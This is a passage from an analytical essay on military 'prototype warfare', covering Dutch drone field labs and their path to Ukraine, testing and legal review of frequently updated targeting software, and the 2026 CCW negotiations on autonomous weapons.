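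For Britain, Hoijtink cites an army laboratory for rapid innovation, a workshop where soldiers and engineers could build things together, and a battalion based in Cyprus for "supercharging experimentation". The battalion was to try new equipment on operations as well as exercises, so it is the British example that best fits her claim that experiments are moving to the battlefield. However, her only evidence was the army's announcements, which described plans.

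The budget of the Dutch army's unit for concept development and experimentation grew from €250,000 in 2017 to €20 million in 2019, when the unit operated about ten "field labs" with start-ups and universities. These figures cover one unit over two years, but they are rarer and better evidence that experimentation has spread than a list of new offices.

The Dutch have kept trying to get prototypes into use faster. At an industry event in 2026, Commodore Henk Doorten, the ministry's head of knowledge and innovation, described fast channels that bypass the normal procurement queue, according to IO+'s *In modern warfare, slow innovation can cost lives* (2026). Doorten wants to turn working prototypes into battle-ready equipment in months. The channels are for technology that has shown clear operational value, so at least in principle a failed trial should not lead to adoption. Doorten complained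 that good prototypes get stuck, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that armed forces regard experimenting as the goal.

### From a Dutch field lab to Ukraine

One of the Dutch field labs has a link to an actual war. In 2019 the defence ministry brought together the army's robotics unit, the research institute TNO and two companies, Milrem Robotics and Tective, in Project SPEAR to develop swarms of autonomous drones that would accompany an uncrewed ground vehicle. A start-up called Avalor AI grew out of the project. Gould, Linde Arentze and Hoijtink describe this history in a 2024 book chapter, *Assembling the Future of Warfare*, which Intimacies of Remote Warfare summarises.

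Some of the entrepreneurs involved did not want to make weapons. One said in 2022, "I do not want the drones we deliver to be weaponized", but admitted to not being sure who would decide this. The ministry reassured hesitant partners that the technology had uses beyond direct combat and that full autonomy was not on the agenda.

Avalor's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, told a symposium in 2022 that the company could train its swarms only in simulation, because it had no data that captured the unpredictability of real fighting. In early 2024 Kajsa Ollongren, by then the defence minister, took a delegation of Dutch start-ups to Ukraine, where Avalor signed contracts to combine its software with Ukrainian drones. The plan was now to use "independent" and "deadlier" drones at the front. Korthals Altes saw battlefield experience as a way to improve the product, and hoped that his Ukrainian partners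 would supply the Dutch ministry after the war.

The ministry technically did not break its word, since the contracts were between companies. But the minister led the delegation, and the earlier assurances did not control what later happened to the software. The episode is good evidence that a technology's makers can lose control over its purpose as it moves from a trial to a customer. It is not evidence of whether the drones worked, because the summary describes contracts and intentions but no results from the front.

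Ukraine made this kind of arrangement official in July 2025, when Brave1, the government's defence-technology organisation, opened a scheme called Test in Ukraine. Foreign firms send equipment and train Ukrainian soldiers online, and the soldiers test it and report on how it performed. Ukraine sees new weapons early, and the firms learn things they couldn't learn on a test range. The firms may also gain a selling point, since Intimacies of Remote Warfare had already noticed that buyers were interested in products labelled "Ukraine-tested".

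Hoijtink has increasingly turned to such cases. The University of Antwerp lists her 2025 essay "War as a testing ground for military AI" (title translated from Dutch), published in the journal *Samenleving en politiek*. According to a summary by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, she argued in a Dutch broadcast about Gaza and Ukraine that AI speeds up targeting and reduces human control over life-and-death decisions. She also warned that people delegate responsibility for civilian harm to the technology.

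Ukraine is the strongest evidence for her claim that companies and ministries now see war as a chance to learn, but weak evidence for the further claim that this makes wars endless. Russia's invasion caused the fighting, and the firms came because there was already a war. The Ukrainians also differ from the people "over there" on whom outsiders impose experiments, since their government invites the firms and has every reason to reject equipment that fails. But the risk is still unequal, because if a Dutch company's software fails at the front, the company gets useful data while a Ukrainian crew may get killed.

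### Whether criticism has stopped experiments

In her 2022 article, Hoijtink reports that Google left Maven and that LIMC was suspended, yet she still holds that calling a project a "mere" experiment fends off critics. She argues that such projects are "structural" parts of a broader regime of experimentation, so critics who stop one project leave the ambition behind it intact. Gould and colleagues concede a little more, writing that the appeal to experiment was "only partly successful" in calming the public, but that the networks and habits formed at LIMC remained.

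Later events partly support this. In response to criticism, the army dissolved LIMC on 30 March 2022, but it turned the unit's staff into a preparatory group for an Information Manoeuvre Centre, which it had been planning before the pandemic. Critics also pushed Google out of Maven, but other contractors continued the work.

But the terms changed after the exposure, as the ministry hired more lawyers and privacy staff and required data projects to involve lawyers before they start. The commission advised that future experiments have a written plan, a risk assessment and safeguards. Ollongren accepted its conclusions in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2023). She also announced a study of simulated training with invented personal data, which would let soldiers practise without watching real citizens.

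Gould and colleagues criticise the commission for wanting a more flexible law rather than a more restrained army. They have a point, because the commission recommended new legislation while declining to judge how serious the supposed threats were or whether the army needed these methods. But they leave out the commission's first lesson, that the armed forces may never deploy themselves, and its warning against letting the army become a third intelligence service.

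Whether the critics won depends on what they wanted. The ministry's lawyers asked for a legal basis, and the rules that followed gave them much of what they wanted. Critics who objected to the army analysing public opinion at all got much less. Hoijtink's answer holds for these critics. If it were applied to the lawyers too, no reform could count as a success for critics unless the armed forces also gave up the technology.

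Lawyers objected within days of LIMC's founding and were right about the law, yet the unit ran for eight months and stopped only after journalists wrote about it. Most military experiments are more secret than LIMC, and many take place abroad, where the people affected can't call a minister to parliament. Internal criticism may be no more effective in those cases, and journalists are less likely to find out about them.

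LIMC's opponents seldom discussed whether its reports were any good. The unit correctly forecast a second wave of infections in August 2020, though this was not a bold prediction. There is no comparable check on the disinformation reports, and Gould and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how the police and the counter-terrorism coordinator used LIMC's predictions.

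## What field experimentation means for testing, accountability and arms control

The Dutch army ran LIMC for eight months without deciding in advance what result would make it end the experiment. In conventional acquisition, officials set the requirements early, and testers later judge the system against them. Sending prototypes into the field weakens that check. It can also make it harder to determine who is responsible for a mistake and which weapons a treaty covers.

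Hoijtink wrote little about these consequences in 2022. Lawyers and diplomats have worked them out in more detail, mostly without using the phrase "prototype warfare".

### Passing a test and learning from use

An acceptance test compares a finished system with a standard that officials chose beforehand. For example, a vehicle-recognition program might have to find 95 of every 100 military vehicles in daylight, and its maker can't lower that number after seeing the result. But the test covers only what the requirement specifies, so a program that passes in daylight may be useless at dusk.

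Soldiers and engineers can learn from using a system without setting a pass mark. Soldiers report what went wrong, engineers change the program, and the soldiers try again. They may discover in the first week that the system has a problem at dusk, even though nobody thought to put it in a requirement. But without a pass mark, almost any result can count as progress. This follows from Hoijtink's claim that armed forces treat failure as useful data, although she doesn't apply it to test procedures.

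An army could combine the methods by setting a pass mark for each new version. Kaushal and Louth complain that procurement puts assurance ahead of learning, but they also expect iteration to control long-term risk. A fault in ten prototypes does less damage than the same fault in a whole fleet. Commanders can also limit how a prototype is used, for example by keeping it away from civilians or letting it observe but not shoot. QinetiQ accepts that using equipment at an earlier stage is worthwhile only if forces can do it safely.

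This is a good reply for faults that soldiers notice. Operators know at once when a drone crashes in rain. But if a program marks a civilian lorry as military and a pilot destroys it from a distance, the error may never be discovered, and the strike may even be recorded as a success. Early trials will therefore probably improve equipment's reliability faster than its ability to tell soldiers from civilians.

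American policy has moved towards speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to cut about half its staff. The office provided an independent check on the services' own testing. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 described moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

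In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to a Chinese news-agency summary of a Washington Post investigation (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The existing 2023 directive relies on human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also requires testers to confirm that safety features still work after a software change. By late September the government had not published a replacement, so it was unclear whether these requirements would remain.

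### When a weapon needs a legal review

A legal review of a weapon assesses whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty therefore begins well before mass production. It has no exemption for unfinished equipment, so an army should review prototypes before sending them into combat. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

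Article 36 does not mention software updates. Diplomats took up the question in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting possible rules. *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, includes a provisionally agreed provision that states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The experts changed the draft before adopting a final version in September 2026, so the December text shows only what states were willing to discuss.

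A new layout for the operator's screen would probably need no review under this rule, while a model retrained to recognise a new kind of target would. Many updates fall between these two cases. Engineers might retrain a model to cope with snow and accidentally change how it classifies vehicles at night. They would only learn this by testing, so an army may have to test an update before it knows whether the update needs a legal review.

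Klaudia Klonowska, who did her doctoral research at the Asser Institute and the Amsterdam Law School, calls this kind of constant adjustment "tinkering". Her dissertation, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners about AI decision-support systems, which advise people on targets or plans. She argues that engineers who keep modifying and retraining these systems also shape legal norms. This could happen, for example, through the standard of the reasonable commander. If commanders routinely rely on a program whose error rate nobody knows, doing so may come to seem reasonable.

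Hoijtink writes about the confidence score, a number that a program attaches to its own output, meant to help users trust it. A score of 90 per cent is informative only if the program is right about nine times in ten when it gives that score. Retraining the program can make its scores unreliable without any visible change on the screen.

In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, Klonowska said that tinkering is necessary because engineers have to adapt a system to what commanders need. But she added that armed forces usually can't test the updated system adequately, and that a small change to the code can have large consequences. "Usually" may be too strong, since engineers can rerun automated tests overnight. Those tests will catch a known fault if it returns, but they are much less likely to catch a failure in new conditions, which are often the reason for the update.

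Klonowska reaches a conclusion similar to Hoijtink's. She thinks the promise of gradual improvement hides shortcomings inherent in the technology. Her support is useful because she drew on interviews with practitioners, whereas Hoijtink relied mostly on public statements. But Klonowska also finds that armed forces integrate AI slowly and with difficulty, which fits less well with the picture of an institution rushing from one experiment to the next.

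### A hypothetical update

In a hypothetical case, a brigade uses a program that marks military lorries in drone video, and an officer decides whether to strike each one. The army tested version 1 and its lawyers reviewed it before the brigade deployed. In the sixth week, the enemy starts covering its lorries with tarpaulins, and the program finds only 60 per cent of them. The brigade's commander asks for a fix. An engineer from the supplier, who works at the headquarters, retrains the program overnight on 400 new images. Version 2 finds 90 per cent, and the brigade starts using it in the morning.

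The engineer did not check how often version 2 marks civilian lorries that also have covers. On a road with 10 military and 400 civilian lorries, the two versions would perform like this:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Military lorries marked | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Civilian lorries marked | 2 of 400 | 20 of 400 |
| Civilian share of all marked lorries | 25% | 69% |

The update is a success by the only measure anyone checked. Two days later, version 2 marks a lorry full of people fleeing the fighting. The officer on duty trusts the new version, has less than a minute to decide, and approves the strike.

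The army's testers had checked version 1, but only the engineer had checked version 2, and only for one kind of error. The commander asked for the change, but nobody formally approved the result, perhaps because nobody thought of it as a new system. This is plausible, since Intimacies of Remote Warfare describes prototype warfare units as starting initiatives "often without formal approval".

The lawyers had also approved version 1. An update that marks ten times as many civilian lorries surely has a significant impact on target identification, so the December draft would seem to require a new review. But the draft covers weapons that engage targets without an operator's intervention, and here an officer approved the strike. Rules for autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover this case, even though the officer added little to the program's assessment.

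The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation if the strike was unlawful. Prosecutors would struggle to convict the officer or the commander of a war crime, because an honest mistake about a target usually isn't one. An inquiry could still examine whether they took feasible precautions, such as a second look at the video. The engineer made the decisive error but had no authority to order a strike. Klonowska points out that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to states and not to companies. The supplier could be held liable only under its contract or national law. Calling version 2 an experiment, as the Dutch minister did with LIMC, would not change any of these responsibilities.

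An advocate of prototype warfare could fairly reply that a little more work would have exposed the error. The engineer could have tested version 2 on civilian lorries, and the brigade could have run both versions side by side for a day. Refusing the update would also have been risky, since version 1 was missing four military lorries in ten and the troops in them were dangerous. But precautions take time, and the brigade wanted a quick fix because it was short of time. Klonowska makes the related point that the law often requires precautions only where they are feasible, and forces that operate at high speed may have no time for extra ones.

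### Looking further back than the strike

Hoijtink and Jaarsma (2025), in *Technologies That Kill and the Companies That Design Them*, argue that legal scholars have concentrated on how armed forces use AI and should pay as much attention to how companies build it. They want researchers to examine design processes, organisational cultures and the role of private firms. In the lorry case, an investigator who took this advice would ask why the engineer measured missed lorries and ignored civilian ones, and what testing the contract required. Both questions fall outside an inquiry limited to the minute in which the officer decided.

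Klonowska gives a recent reason to look at companies, the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's Claude software in targeting operations. In her view, it showed how much influence such firms can have, but also that they didn't know clearly how the armed forces would use their systems. This complicates the case for blaming designers, because a company can hardly test for a use it doesn't know about.

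Hoijtink continues this research in "Tracing algorithmic harm", a 2026 article in *Critical Studies on Security* that the University of Antwerp lists with the subtitle "from innovation to deployment and impact on civilians". A research project with a similar title follows military algorithms in Ukraine and Gaza from their developers to the civilians they affect. It also aims to show the public the "lines of responsibility" through a virtual-reality experience and what the researchers call a "think tool".

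Tracing responsibility through a longer chain of people is more accurate, but it may divide the blame among too many of them for anyone to act on it. An army could guard against this by requiring one named person to sign for each version before anyone uses it. That rule would be hard to reconcile with Kaushal and Louth's proposal to move liability for fast-track projects from individual officials to the institution, though they were thinking of procurement rules rather than civilian deaths.

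### Rules for weapons that keep changing

Hoijtink's project Deadly Design also begins with engineers. She writes in the project summary on the University of Antwerp website that, without international restrictions on autonomous weapons, the engineers who design them largely determine how they operate and with what effect. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Hoijtink set out to study how designers decide whom such a weapon can kill and when, using archives, interviews and observations at military trade fairs. Her premise may overstate engineers' influence, since armed forces also shape a weapon by choosing what to buy and where to use it, and humanitarian law already restricts them.

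Constant updates may make these weapons harder to regulate, though much of the argument for this is inference. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the CCW dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each with rules for a specific category of weapon. In the 1995 protocol, states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. That ban applied to a fairly stable object, because a laser built to blind people keeps that function. A drone, by contrast, may leave the factory under remote control and become an autonomous weapon after a software update, with no visible change.

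A list of banned models would soon be out of date. Kaushal and Louth report that development cycles at Subsea Craft can be as short as 100 days, while the CCW's experts met for a total of 30 days over three years.

Negotiators have therefore tried to define autonomous weapons by what they do. The December draft covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This definition and the draft's rules on use apply to new versions of a weapon as easily as to old ones. Under these rules, states should limit the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates.

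Rules of this kind avoid the problem of fixed types, but they still depend on testing. A commander can restrict a weapon to one valley for one hour without knowing much about its software. But the draft also forbids using a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit, and the commander has to know how the current version behaves to meet that requirement. The machine-learning rule wouldn't help in a case like the lorries, where an engineer made the change. Human control has a similar weakness if the person has a minute to decide and doesn't know what changed overnight. Foreign inspectors would know even less, because a drone they examined on Monday might run different software on Tuesday.

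The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), another summary of the Washington Post investigation. The diplomats removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review the military targets an AI system has identified.

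The first of these deletions matters most for prototypes. An army fields a prototype partly to learn how it behaves, and a predictability rule would have required it to learn more beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons probably won't know whom or what the weapons will strike.

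The final report retains limits on the scale, duration and area of operations, and the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, called the report "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained at the same meeting about last-minute deletions. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

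### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, at the end of a review conference in Geneva, the CCW's members agreed to start writing international rules on autonomous weapons. They instructed the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final document. The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The group will meet for ten days a year, beginning in March 2027, and report in 2028. It will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

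This is a modest advance. The 2023 mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), only allowed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", whereas the group now has to write the instrument itself. Most states wanted much more. In October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to proceed to negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so the United States and Russia, which both voted against, could each block that decision.

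*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to pursue rules elsewhere. They might well get stronger rules there, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the countries building the most advanced weapons could stay out.

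The United States had proposed a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could apply such a text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice change. This is a serious argument where weapons change every few months, because amending a treaty can take years. But a rule offers civilians little protection if a government can drop it as soon as its newest prototype doesn't comply with it.

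A binding protocol could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating procedures instead of designs. It could require states to test and review every version that changes how a weapon selects targets, and to record who approved each one. The December draft already said that states "should" carry out testing and reviews of significant modifications, but it did not require them to. The experts could strengthen this language when they meet in March, but any one state could block the change.
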